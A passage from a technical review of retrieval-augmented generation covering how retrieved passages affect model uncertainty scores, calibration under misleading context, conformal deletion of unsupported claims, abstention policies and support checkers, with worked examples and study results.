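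Bad passages can hurt stronger models too. Single retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.6 points here and by 5.0 on the published clinical cases. The improved system beat single retrieval for all nine models, so some form of clean-up still helps if the system is going to search anyway. But the two strongest models did better still without searching. We don't know how much the filter contributed to the gain for the newer models, because Kim and colleagues tested it separately only on the two Llama models. Its benefit had almost disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter version.

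These questions favour not searching, because they test established knowledge that a strong model has probably learned. But it cannot have learned hospital protocols, recent guidelines or a patient's own records. On the study's 2,019 private dermatology records, the improved system raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 10.5 points for the 8B model and 5.3 for the 70B model, compared with no retrieval. The researchers could not run the GPT models on these records because the records had to stay on the hospital's computers.

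Levy and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model that writes the answers, keeping the passages and prompt the same. The faithfulness score rose from 0.565 to 0.749 for the lightest pipeline, and from 0.765 to 0.792 for the one with three rounds of verification. They infer that a better model partly substitutes for a more complex pipeline. However, the gains did not shrink consistently as the pipelines got heavier, since the heaviest gained 0.083, slightly more than the standard one (0.075). Under both models, the heavier pipelines were no more faithful than the standard one.

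With reasoning models, another approach is to keep the passages but move them. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) places them in the model's reasoning instead of the user's prompt. This raised F1 for Qwen3 models when the passages were random, and raised it more when they contained false information, which a relevance filter can miss. A DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen gained less.

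## Why uncertainty scores mislead after retrieval

After a model answers with retrieved passages in its prompt, a system can score the model's uncertainty again to decide whether to show the user the answer. This filter needs a score that stays high when the answer is wrong, but passages tend to lower the score whether or not they help. FLARE avoids this problem when it scores drafts, because the model writes them without passages, but it never rechecks the sentence the model rewrites after retrieval.

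### How passages change the score

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested Llama-2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B on about 3,000 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The models answered every question ten times without a passage, ten times with a randomly chosen irrelevant passage and ten times with a relevant one. The study also used passages from ordinary retrievers such as BM25.

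They calculated seven uncertainty scores from these answers. One was predictive entropy:

predictive entropy = −(1/10) × Σ ln P(r), summed over the ten answers r

P(r) is the product of the answer's token probabilities, so the score is low when the model gives its answers high probabilities. Another score, here called disagreement, is 1 minus the average similarity between the sampled answers. The table shows the averages on PopQA.

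| Passage | Llama-2 predictive entropy | Llama-2 disagreement | Mistral predictive entropy | Mistral disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.48 |
| Irrelevant | 1.11 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| From BM25 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Relevant | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

A random passage lowered Mistral's disagreement from 0.48 to 0.05, nearly as far as a relevant passage, which lowered it to 0.03. The random passage contained nothing about the question, so this drop cannot come from new knowledge.

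Some of the difference may come from the prompts. The prompt with a passage included an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens, while the prompt without a passage set no limit. Shorter answers have lower predictive entropy, because each extra token multiplies in another probability below 1. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a total negative log-probability of 1.05, compared with 0.42 for four. Short answers also leave less room for differences in wording. Relevant and irrelevant passages used the same prompt, so comparing them avoids this problem. Llama-2's predictive entropy still separated the two clearly, while Mistral's disagreement score barely did.

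Retrieving an irrelevant passage can raise uncertainty, although Soudani and colleagues write that any context lowers it. In their TriviaQA results, an irrelevant passage raised predictive entropy from 1.14 to 1.42 for Llama-2 and from 0.96 to 1.08 for Mistral. More generally, the uncertainty scores often became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones once the prompt contained retrieved passages.

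### Five conditions for a good score

Soudani and colleagues then set out how a good score should change when the system adds a passage. Their main example is the name of Manchester United's stadium, with Old Trafford as the right answer and Wembley Stadium as the wrong one.

| Answer without → with the passage | What the passage does | The score should | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford → Old Trafford | Supports the answer | Fall | Mostly met |
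| Wembley → Wembley | Contradicts the answer | Rise | Mostly failed |
| Wembley → Old Trafford | Supports the new answer | Fall | Met |
| Old Trafford → Wembley | Contradicts the new answer | Rise | Mostly failed |
| Old Trafford → Old Trafford | Has nothing to do with the question | Stay about the same | Mostly failed |

The scores almost always fell after retrieval, so they did well where uncertainty should fall but badly where it should rise. When BM25 passages led Llama-2 to replace a right PopQA answer with a wrong one, its semantic entropy fell from 4.15 to 3.55 and its disagreement from 0.32 to 0.13. In the same situation on TriviaQA, predictive entropy rose as it should, from 0.95 to 1.33.

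These conditions assume that the passages are true and do not contradict one another. Suppose a false passage says the club plays at Wembley, and the model changes its answer from Old Trafford to Wembley. The passage supports the new answer and contradicts the old one, so under the third condition uncertainty should fall. A score that met all five conditions would then indicate confidence in a false answer.

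### Correcting the score with a support checker

The same paper proposes multiplying the uncertainty score U by a factor that depends mainly on whether the passage supports the answer:

corrected score = (1.20 − 0.05e − 0.05s₁ − 0.90s₂) × U

Here, e measures how close in meaning the answers with and without the passage are, s₁ measures how well the passage supports the answer written without it, and s₂ measures how well it supports the final answer. All three range from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the coefficients by trying many combinations on separate questions.

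| Case | Factor |
|---|---|
| Same answer, fully supported | 0.20 |
| New answer, and only the new one is supported | 0.30 |
| Same answer, not supported | 1.15 |
| New answer, but only the old one is supported | 1.15 |
| New answer, and neither is supported | 1.20 |

An unchanged answer with a semantic entropy of 4 would score 0.8 if it was fully supported and 4.6 if it was unsupported, nearly a sixfold difference. Llama-2's average semantic entropy on PopQA varied much less, from 3.13 to 4.86 across all the passage settings. The corrected score therefore depends mostly on support, and the original uncertainty mainly affects the ranking of answers with similar support.

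With MiniCheck, a small model trained to check statements against documents, the correction raised the AUROC of Llama-2's semantic entropy from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. These are large gains for a simple formula, but the formula requires both the support checks and an extra answer generated without passages.

The correction did less for wrong answers that the model kept after retrieval. On Natural Questions, the uncertainty score rose, as it should, in 33.8% of these cases before the correction and 32.5% after it. The share did not change on PopQA and rose from 35.8% to 49.8% on TriviaQA. One likely reason is that a distracting passage can seem to support a wrong answer, and the checker then lowers the score further.

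### Confident answers from false passages

Newer models also become confident in false claims from the passages they are given. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini write misleading context for questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They sampled 15 answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9B, an Arabic-centred model, and selected questions that a model mostly answered correctly without context but mostly incorrectly with the misleading context. On these questions, the misleading context narrowed the distribution of uncertainty and shifted it towards lower values, most of all for Gemma, although uncertainty should have risen.

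In one example, Qwen received a context in which an invented "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election. It named him as president, with higher logits than it had given "Joe Biden" without context.

The experiment has two limitations. Its prompt told the models to answer strictly from the sources, so their answers partly reflect that instruction. Its uncertainty measure also averaged only the most confident tokens in each answer, so it could miss uncertainty in the rest. But many deployed systems use similar instructions, and in those systems low uncertainty may only mean that the model found a clear answer in the text. When a retrieved passage changes the model's answer, uncertainty can fall in the same way whether the passage is true or false.

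Wording can mislead users in the same way. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B three false passages for each of 100 questions. Both models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given without retrieval. Much of this was not due to the falsehoods, since the models also abandoned 38% and 42% of these answers when given ordinary Wikipedia passages.

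The difference in tone was larger. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), and wrong answers based on false passages scored about 1.6 points higher than wrong answers based on Wikipedia. So the Wikipedia errors were mostly hedged and the others mostly assertive. The 1.6-point difference is only a rough estimate, since one person rated a small sample.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that a model scored 92.8% on a set of factual questions without passages and 36.0% with false passages. The paper also finds that instructions to treat doubtful context sceptically were not enough to solve the problem.

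### Stated confidence and search agents

Asking the model to state its confidence does not avoid the problem either. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its share of right answers. With retrieved passages, the gap averaged more than 0.4 for each of four open models. A model that is 90% confident but right half the time has a gap of 0.4.

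To find the cause, the researchers gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, alone or with two others. Adding irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence and lowered the AUROC of their confidence scores by 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.7% for a DeepSeek model distilled into Llama. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer left confidence about the same, although the passages now contradicted one another, and calibration error rose by about a third.

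Models that run their own searches show the same pattern. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on questions that all three got wrong. On HotpotQA, average stated confidence was 0.859 without search, 0.911 when a prompt told the model to search, and 0.967 after reinforcement learning with a search tool. On Natural Questions, the corresponding figures were 0.879, 0.901 and 0.948. Because all three versions were compared on the same questions, easier questions cannot explain the rise.

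Reinforcement learning alone does not explain this overconfidence, because models trained to run code became less confident in their wrong answers, with confidence falling from 0.971 to 0.890 on one set of maths problems. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a program's output can expose an error, while a search usually returns something that looks like evidence.

The effect does not appear everywhere. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions. Models can also recognise useless passages if they have a way to say so. In *I Don't Know* (2026), RAG systems built on GPT models answered "I don't know" in 114 of 120 runs with irrelevant passages, and those built on Mistral models did so in all 120. Incomplete passages were harder, and the plain GPT system still answered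 19 of 30 questions confidently.

### Scoring claims in longer answers

A long answer can mix statements from the passages with others from parametric knowledge. FRANQ, which Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, splits the answer into single claims and scores each one by

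P(true) = s × P_with + (1 − s) × P_without

where s is a support checker's estimate that the passages support the claim. P_with comes from the probability of the claim's tokens with the passages in the prompt, and P_without from the probability of the same tokens after the system removes the passages. A small set of labelled claims is used to turn both into estimates of truth.

Suppose a claim has little support in the retrieved passages (s = 0.2), P_with is 0.9 and P_without is 0.4. FRANQ's score is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. A standard score would reflect only the 0.9, but FRANQ gives that probability a weight of 0.2 because the passages barely support the claim. Because FRANQ does not treat unsupported claims as false, it estimates factual accuracy rather than faithfulness.

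Fadeeva and colleagues measured how well each score worked for rejecting false claims, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On long answers to 76 questions, FRANQ's main version beat the best standard score by 0.02 to 0.10 for three models and trailed it by 0.01 for a fourth. Its results were only 0.18 to 0.35, so many false claims would still get through.

They also tested false passages directly, using short answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4o rewrote half of the retrieved passages to include subtle errors. The support checker alone scored −0.03, no better than chance, because an answer copied from a false passage is fully supported by that passage. The model's confidence without passages scored 0.41, semantic entropy with passages 0.45, and FRANQ 0.48. Semantic entropy probably still worked because the other half of the passages were unaltered and could contradict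 the false ones.

On short answers, FRANQ normally uses semantic entropy for supported answers and agreement between samples for unsupported ones. For this test, the researchers replaced semantic entropy with the model's confidence without the passages. A deployed system would have no way to determine when to make that change. Making it permanent would penalise true passages that contain information new to the model, and supplying such information is the main reason for retrieval.

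### False alarms on copied text

Entropy can also be too high when an answer is correct and comes from the passages. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) traces this to induction heads, parts of a model's attention mechanism that copy patterns from earlier text. Disabling the five strongest induction heads on correctly answered questions raised entropy, so these heads normally make the model more certain. But they also activate "entropy neurons", which raise entropy by flattening the output probabilities.

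INTRYGUE multiplies entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. If an answer's highest token entropy is 2.0, its uncertainty score is 0.4 when this measure is 0.2 (the heads are actively copying) and 1.6 when it is 0.8.

The benefit depends on the length of the answer. On long answers from Llama-2-13B, the method had an AUROC of 0.73 for detecting unsupported text, compared with 0.62 for maximum entropy. On short conversational answers from Llama-3.1-8B, it only matched average entropy, at 0.81. It doesn't require generating extra answers, but it needs access to the model's attention weights. Kuleshova and colleagues warn that it measures faithfulness to the retrieved text, so an answer copied from a false passage will get a low uncertainty score.

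### Other measures and training methods

Another approach scores the passages instead of the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) predicts how useful each passage is to the model and treats the answer as uncertain if none is useful. An irrelevant passage therefore cannot lower the uncertainty score just by being in the prompt.

Under a different measure, irrelevant passages can even raise uncertainty. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) turned tasks into multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which returns a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, here about 90%. A larger set means more uncertainty. Adding ten irrelevant documents to ten retrieved ones made most RAG methods less accurate and less certain on two of three tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. The third was a coding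 task on which the model already did well without retrieval.

This does not contradict Soudani and colleagues, because set size takes accuracy into account. Suppose the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2, and on labelled questions this keeps the right option 90% of the time. If noisy passages lower the right options' probabilities, the cutoff has to drop, perhaps to 0.1, to maintain that 90%, and the sets grow. A developer can use this growth to detect that retrieval has become less reliable overall, but only with labelled questions from similar conditions, and cannot use it to tell whether a particular confident answer relies on a false passage.

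Training can improve stated confidence directly. Xuan and colleagues include it in the reward for their search agent. If q is the confidence, from 0 to 1, a correct answer receives 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one receives −β₂q². With both weights set to 1 for illustration, a correct answer receives 1.99 at 90% confidence and 1.36 at 20%, while a wrong one receives −0.81 at 90% and −0.04 at 20%. A correct answer always receives more than a wrong one, so the model cannot do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. Rewards of this kind reduced calibration error by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%.

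Liu, Wang and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples, which lowered calibration error by 10.9% on the kind of questions used in training and 8.0% on others. The examples teach the model to ignore irrelevant passages and to fall back on parametric knowledge when passages conflict, whereas Soudani and colleagues assume that passages are true. This fallback protects against false passages, but the model would keep an outdated answer when an old passage conflicts with one that reports a recent change.

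### Choosing passages by uncertainty

SeaKR and SKILL-RAG also depend on how text in the prompt changes the model's uncertainty. SeaKR compares passages with one another, so any drop in uncertainty common to all of them cancels out. SKILL-RAG compares the model's output with each sentence added to its output with no added text. If almost any text makes the model more likely to report that it knows the answer, useless sentences will pass the filter. Using an unrelated sentence as the baseline would be a fairer test.

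Comparing passages by uncertainty score works only if the score separates useful passages from useless ones. On PopQA, Llama-2's predictive entropy separated them, averaging 0.34 with relevant passages and 1.11 with irrelevant ones. But one of Mistral's agreement scores averaged 0.04 with relevant passages and 0.03 with irrelevant ones, so choosing the passage with the lowest score could select an irrelevant one. Soudani and colleagues did not test the scores that SeaKR and SKILL-RAG use, so it is unclear how often either makes this mistake.

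Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that SeaKR could rank a false passage that states an answer plainly above a true one that only implies it.

Retrieval triggers may also be affected. DRAGIN, for example, may not search again if the passages from its first search lower the model's entropy without containing the next fact it needs. Soudani and colleagues leave active retrieval to future work, so the size of this effect is unknown.

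## Correcting, deleting or withholding uncertain output

After a model drafts an answer, a system can rewrite doubtful statements, delete them or withhold the whole answer. Rewriting is meant to replace errors with correct information. Deleting and withholding only remove text, so they reduce errors but also remove some correct statements. All three require a way to tell correct statements from incorrect ones. Because uncertainty scores tend to fall after retrieval whether or not the passages help, many systems compare statements with retrieved text instead of relying on the model's confidence alone.

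### Correcting doubtful spans

Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, described a correction method in the same year as FLARE and tested it on the same model, text-davinci-003. It also works one sentence at a time:

1. The model lists the key concepts in the sentence it has just written, such as names, dates and places.
2. The system takes the lowest token probability in each concept as the model's confidence in it.
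3. For each doubtful concept, the model writes a yes/no question, and the system runs a web search for it.
4. The model answers the question from the search results.
5. If the answer contradicts the sentence, the model rewrites the sentence using the results. The system adds the new version to the text, and the model continues from there.

In one example, the model wrote that the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler was born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida. The search confirmed the year but not the town, and the model changed the birthplace to Austin, Texas.

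The method uses the lowest probability because an average can hide a low value. When naming the president, a model may give "Joe" a low probability, but once it has written "Joe", "Biden" is almost certain, which raises the average. Looking only at key concepts also excludes the prepositions that can trigger needless searches in FLARE. This made the signal somewhat better at finding wrong sentences, raising the area under its precision-recall curve from 0.568 to 0.623, compared with about 0.48 for random guessing.

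Varshney and colleagues had the model write articles on 150 topics and checked the first five sentences of each against the web. The share of sentences with errors fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. This is a large gain in factual accuracy, but the study did not measure faithfulness.

The researchers also tested detection and rewriting separately. When the system checked every concept, it flagged 86% of the wrong sentences, along with many correct ones. When the model answered the yes/no questions from parametric knowledge instead of search results, it flagged only 64% of the wrong sentences. Rewriting fixed 57.6% of the wrong sentences it received and introduced an error into only 3% of the correct ones.

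Flagging 86% of the errors and fixing 57.6% of those would remove about half of all errors and leave about 24% of sentences wrong. The complete method did better, probably because it corrects each sentence before the model writes the next. Sentences were more often wrong when an earlier one was wrong, so an early correction can prevent later errors.

Some rewrites fixed one error in a sentence and left another. Others changed the subject, such as one that replaced a false sentence calling a "Harry S. Kennedy" the 35th US president with a true one about John F. Kennedy, although the article was supposed to be about Harry. Like FLARE, the system accepts the rewritten sentence without checking it again.

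In *FACTCHECKMATE*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues try to prevent errors. Before the model writes anything, a classifier uses the model's hidden states to predict whether the output will contain an error. If it predicts an error, the system adjusts the hidden states to make the output more factual. This method needs no search, but it gives the user no passage to support the corrected statement.

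### Deleting claims with a conformal threshold

A deletion filter splits an answer into single claims, scores each one, removes those that score below a threshold and joins the rest into a shorter answer. The threshold is hard to choose. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) sets it with conformal prediction, so that a chosen share of answers will contain no false claims.

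The method needs a calibration set, which is a sample of answers whose claims people have labelled as true or false. For each answer, the system finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rick Mahler was a baseball pitcher | 0.95 | True |
| He was born in Jupiter, Florida | 0.70 | False |
| He was born in 1953 | 0.60 | True |

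Only claims that score above the threshold are kept. Removing the false claim takes a threshold of 0.70, which also deletes the correct birth year. An answer with no false claims needs no deletions, so it gets the lowest possible threshold.

The system then sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest. With n calibration answers and a target error rate α, it uses the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

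where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 answers and a 10% error target, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the system takes the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.82, it deletes every claim in a new answer that scores 0.82 or less.

This works even though nobody has labelled the new answer's claims, so nobody knows what threshold it would need. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, that threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in a ranking with the 99 calibration thresholds. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration threshold, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

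The guarantee requires correct labels and exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration questions and the new one would not change the probabilities. It holds even if the scores are useless, but the threshold will then be so high that few claims remain.

### What the guarantee means

A 90% target means at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no false claims. It does not mean each claim has a 90% chance of being true. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims.

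The guarantee is also an average over all questions. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the filter removes every false claim from 97% of the easy answers but only 62% of the hard ones. The average is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%, so the filter meets a 90% target while failing on 38% of the hard questions. If users later ask hard questions 60% of the time, the same threshold succeeds on only 0.4 × 97% + 0.6 × 62% = 76% of answers.

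Results also depend on which answers are in the calibration set. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled answers in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. Across these splits, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Some of that variation comes from the small test halves, but a developer who calibrates on only 25 labelled answers could still end up well below the target.

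Their experiments used GPT-4 without retrieval. To score a claim, they sampled five more answers and counted how many contained it. On short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, the share rose by about 15 points and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, it removed about 10% for a similar gain. A filtered biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy still described his career but no longer gave his date or place of birth.

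### Deleting claims after retrieval

Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, adapted the method to RAG. Their score uses the passages instead of the model's confidence:

score(c) = the largest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d) over all retrieved passages d

Here c is the claim, x is the question and sim is the similarity of two embeddings. Negative scores become zero. If a passage has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the claim, the claim scores at least 0.72.

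A claim's similarity to a passage is a rough measure of whether the passage supports it. A passage stating that Mahler was born in Austin, Texas, is probably very similar to the claim that he was born in Jupiter, Florida, although it contradicts the claim. False claims like this raise the threshold, which makes the filter delete many true claims.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied this score to a system that searches up to three times in a fixed loop. A follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), let the model decide whether to search again. There, the first similarity in the formula compares a passage with the query that found it, which may differ from the user's question.

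Both studies used 60 questions from each of three test sets, with 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The model that wrote the answers also labelled the claims as supported or not. In the first study it used both the passages and the reference answer to do this, so "supported" mostly measures faithfulness but also partly reflects factual accuracy.

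The table shows the results for GPT-6 Luna in the follow-up study. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Remaining answers that are fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100 | 100 | 81.4 |
| | 90 | 79.6 | 62.3 | 88.8 |
| | 95 | 36.5 | 23.6 | 95.2 |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100 | 100 | 65.3 |
| | 90 | 51.4 | 36.0 | 84.5 |
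| | 95 | 17.2 | 10.7 | 89.1 |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100 | 100 | 85.3 |
| | 90 | 74.4 | 69.7 | 89.4 |
| | 95 | 51.2 | 43.2 | 95.6 |

The remaining answers were more faithful, but the filter removed much of the output. For 100 questions from Natural Questions, the unfiltered system gave about 65 fully supported answers and 35 with at least one unsupported claim. With a 95% target, about 15 questions would get a fully supported answer, two would get a flawed one and 83 would get none. Some of the 15 supported answers would also be shorter than before.

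The first study shows that the headline figure can be misleading. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions and a 95% target, 96.4% of answers met the criterion, but 90.3% of all answers were empty. Of the answers that still contained claims, 72% were fully supported. Without a filter, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported across the study's six combinations of model and test set, so the few answers left after filtering may have been no more faithful than unfiltered ones.

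The small calibration sets made the losses worse. With 30 answers and a 95% target, k = ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the system uses the highest of the 30 thresholds. A single false claim with an unusually high score can then set the threshold for every new answer. With 99 calibration answers, the system would use the 95th-lowest threshold and ignore the four above it.

Requiring every claim in an answer to be supported is also harder for long answers. *CiteGuard* instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of unsupported claims among those the system keeps. It turns each claim's evidence score into a p-value, which is the chance of a score at least that high if the claim were unsupported. One of the procedures it uses, Benjamini-Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

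p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

where q is the allowed false discovery rate. It keeps the first k claims. Suppose five claims have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, and q is 10%. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the system keeps the first three claims.

This keeps more text but allows an occasional unsupported claim, a tradeoff that may not always be worthwhile. Mohri and Hashimoto found little benefit when they relaxed their own guarantee to require only a chosen fraction of the claims in each answer to be correct.

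### When questions or answers shift

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when calibration data no longer match the answers a system produces (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*). They gave the model a reference text for each question, so search errors could not affect the results.

One test used a threshold calibrated on 50 answers from GPT-4 to filter answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without false claims fell below the target, especially at strict targets and on maths problems. With some scores, the filter still met the target, but by deleting many more true claims. A developer who replaces the model therefore needs to label new answers, even if the questions stay the same.

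In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply as the number of false claims rose. When they also added enough false claims to the calibration answers, the filter met its target again but left many more answers empty. Adding too few left it below the target, and a developer would not know the right number in advance.

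Retrieval can also break the exchangeability assumption. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, use conformal prediction earlier in the pipeline, to keep only the retrieved text that probably comes from the right source. This improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets, but they warn that the guarantee does not hold in general, because exchangeability depends on how the retriever is set up.

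### Withholding whole answers

Systems can also abstain when an answer looks too doubtful. Designers then have to weigh the error rate among the answers shown against coverage, the share of questions that get an answer.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. It withholds the 200 most doubtful, and 120 of these are wrong.

| Policy | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Error rate | Right answers shown |
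|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 700 |
| Withhold the 200 most doubtful | 800 | 180 | 22.5% | 620 |
| Withhold 200 at random | 800 | 240 | 30% | 560 |

The filter cuts the error rate from 30% to 22.5%, but it also withholds 80 correct answers and reduces coverage to 80%. Withholding answers at random would also remove some wrong ones but leave the error rate unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from how well the signal identifies wrong answers.

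Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much harm errors do. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts c, the filter helps when 120c is greater than 80, so c must be above 0.67. A medical system would easily meet this threshold, but a brainstorming tool might not.

Reaching a lower error rate means withholding more correct answers. To reach 15% with a signal that stays equally good, the system would have to withhold about 333 answers, including 133 correct ones. Real signals usually get worse as a system withholds more, because it withholds the most doubtful answers first, so it would lose more correct answers than this.

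### Checking whether the passages suffice

A model may be wrong because the retrieved passages contain too little information, so a system could abstain in those cases. Joren and colleagues call passages sufficient if they contain enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. Applying this label does not require a reference answer, so a deployed system can use it.

For example, a passage stating only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A false page can also be sufficient if it clearly answers the question, as Germain's page about hot-dog-eating reporters did.

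The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label passages, with instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. An older entailment model reached 82.6%, even though it was given the reference answer. Entailment is a narrower test because passages may support a plausible answer other than the reference one.

Models often failed to abstain when the passages were insufficient. Gemma 2 27B, the smallest model in the comparison, had particular trouble avoiding wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro but gave fewer right answers. Even with sufficient passages, models usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

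The models also abstained less often when given passages, much as they do with search tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this fall is desirable, since the passages let the models answer more questions correctly.

Leading models still answer many questions correctly when the retrieved passages are insufficient, so withholding all of those answers would be too strict. Joren and colleagues instead feed the sufficiency label and the model's confidence into a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates the risk that the answer is wrong. The system withholds the answer if that risk is too high.

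To measure the confidence of Gemma, an open model, they sampled 20 answers and repeatedly asked the model whether its answers were correct. Because this would cost too much with commercial models, they instead asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

Among the answers shown, accuracy was usually 2% to 10% higher with the combination than with confidence alone. With Gemma on HotpotQA, the gain exceeded 10% when the system answered only the questions with the lowest estimated risk. With Gemini on HotpotQA, it exceeded 5% when the system answered about 70% of questions. Gemma showed no gain on MuSiQue, where it answered only 18.4% of questions correctly and the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero.

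The multi-hop results might improve with a better labeller. To save computation, this system labelled passages with a smaller model that could not process them all at once, so it split the text into chunks and counted the passages as sufficient if any one chunk was. This method can wrongly label the passages as insufficient when a question needs facts from two chunks.

Joren and colleagues also tried to train models to abstain by replacing some answers in the training data with "I don't know". The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. For Mistral, training could raise the abstention rate but reduce the number of correct answers. A separate filter avoids this side effect, and a developer can adjust its threshold without retraining the model.

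### Confidence filters and support checkers

Filters that use confidence and those that use a support checker remove different claims.

| | Passages support the claim | Passages do not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model is confident | Both filters keep it | Only the confidence filter keeps it |
| Model is hesitant | Only the support checker keeps it | Both filters delete it |

Suppose the retrieved passages describe Manchester United's history but never name its stadium. A model may still write "Old Trafford" with high confidence. A support checker would delete this true claim because no passage supports it. Now suppose a passage gives the capacity of the Androscoggin Bank Colisée as 3,677, and the model splits its probability between "3,677" and "about 3,700". A confidence filter might delete the number even though the passage supports it.

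A support checker is the natural choice for faithfulness because it tests that property directly. Chen and colleagues compared support checkers with confidence scores in conformal deletion. The checkers were small entailment models, and the confidence scores came from larger language models asked to rate each claim. The best checker, which compared the claim with the whole reference text at once, matched or outperformed the confidence scores on biographies.

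In that experiment, the researchers used a person's Wikipedia page as the reference text and treated it as true. Supported claims were therefore accurate by definition, which favours a checker. The language models also saw the reference text when they rated claims, so the experiment did not test confidence from parametric knowledge alone. Larger language models were not reliably better at rating claims.

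Chen and colleagues report that the checkers needed over 100 times less compute. Their estimates for a single call, about 0.49 trillion operations for the smallest checker and 14.4 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, differ by a factor of 29. The hundredfold figure may come from sampling several ratings per claim, which improved the confidence scores but multiplied the compute required.

When the aim is factual accuracy, confidence can be a better signal than the support checker. Fadeeva and colleagues compared the two on short answers, again scoring random rejection as 0 and perfect rejection as 1. Semantic entropy, the confidence measure, scored 0.53 against the checker's 0.21 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.52 against 0.22 with an 8-billion-parameter one, and 0.26 against 0.16 with Gemma 12B. The checker did better only with Falcon 3B, scoring 0.37 against 0.28.

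Both signals were weak on long answers. The checker scored between 0.06 and 0.23, and the probability of a claim's tokens scored between −0.03 and 0.26. The models had been prompted to take half of their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge. That would produce many true but unsupported claims, which a checker cannot distinguish from false ones.

FRANQ, which combines the two signals, worked better with the checker's score as a probability than with a yes/no decision. Many claims had only partial support, and a yes/no label discards that information. The checker added 0.5 seconds to an answer that took 2.2 seconds to write, and the full method added 1.7 seconds.

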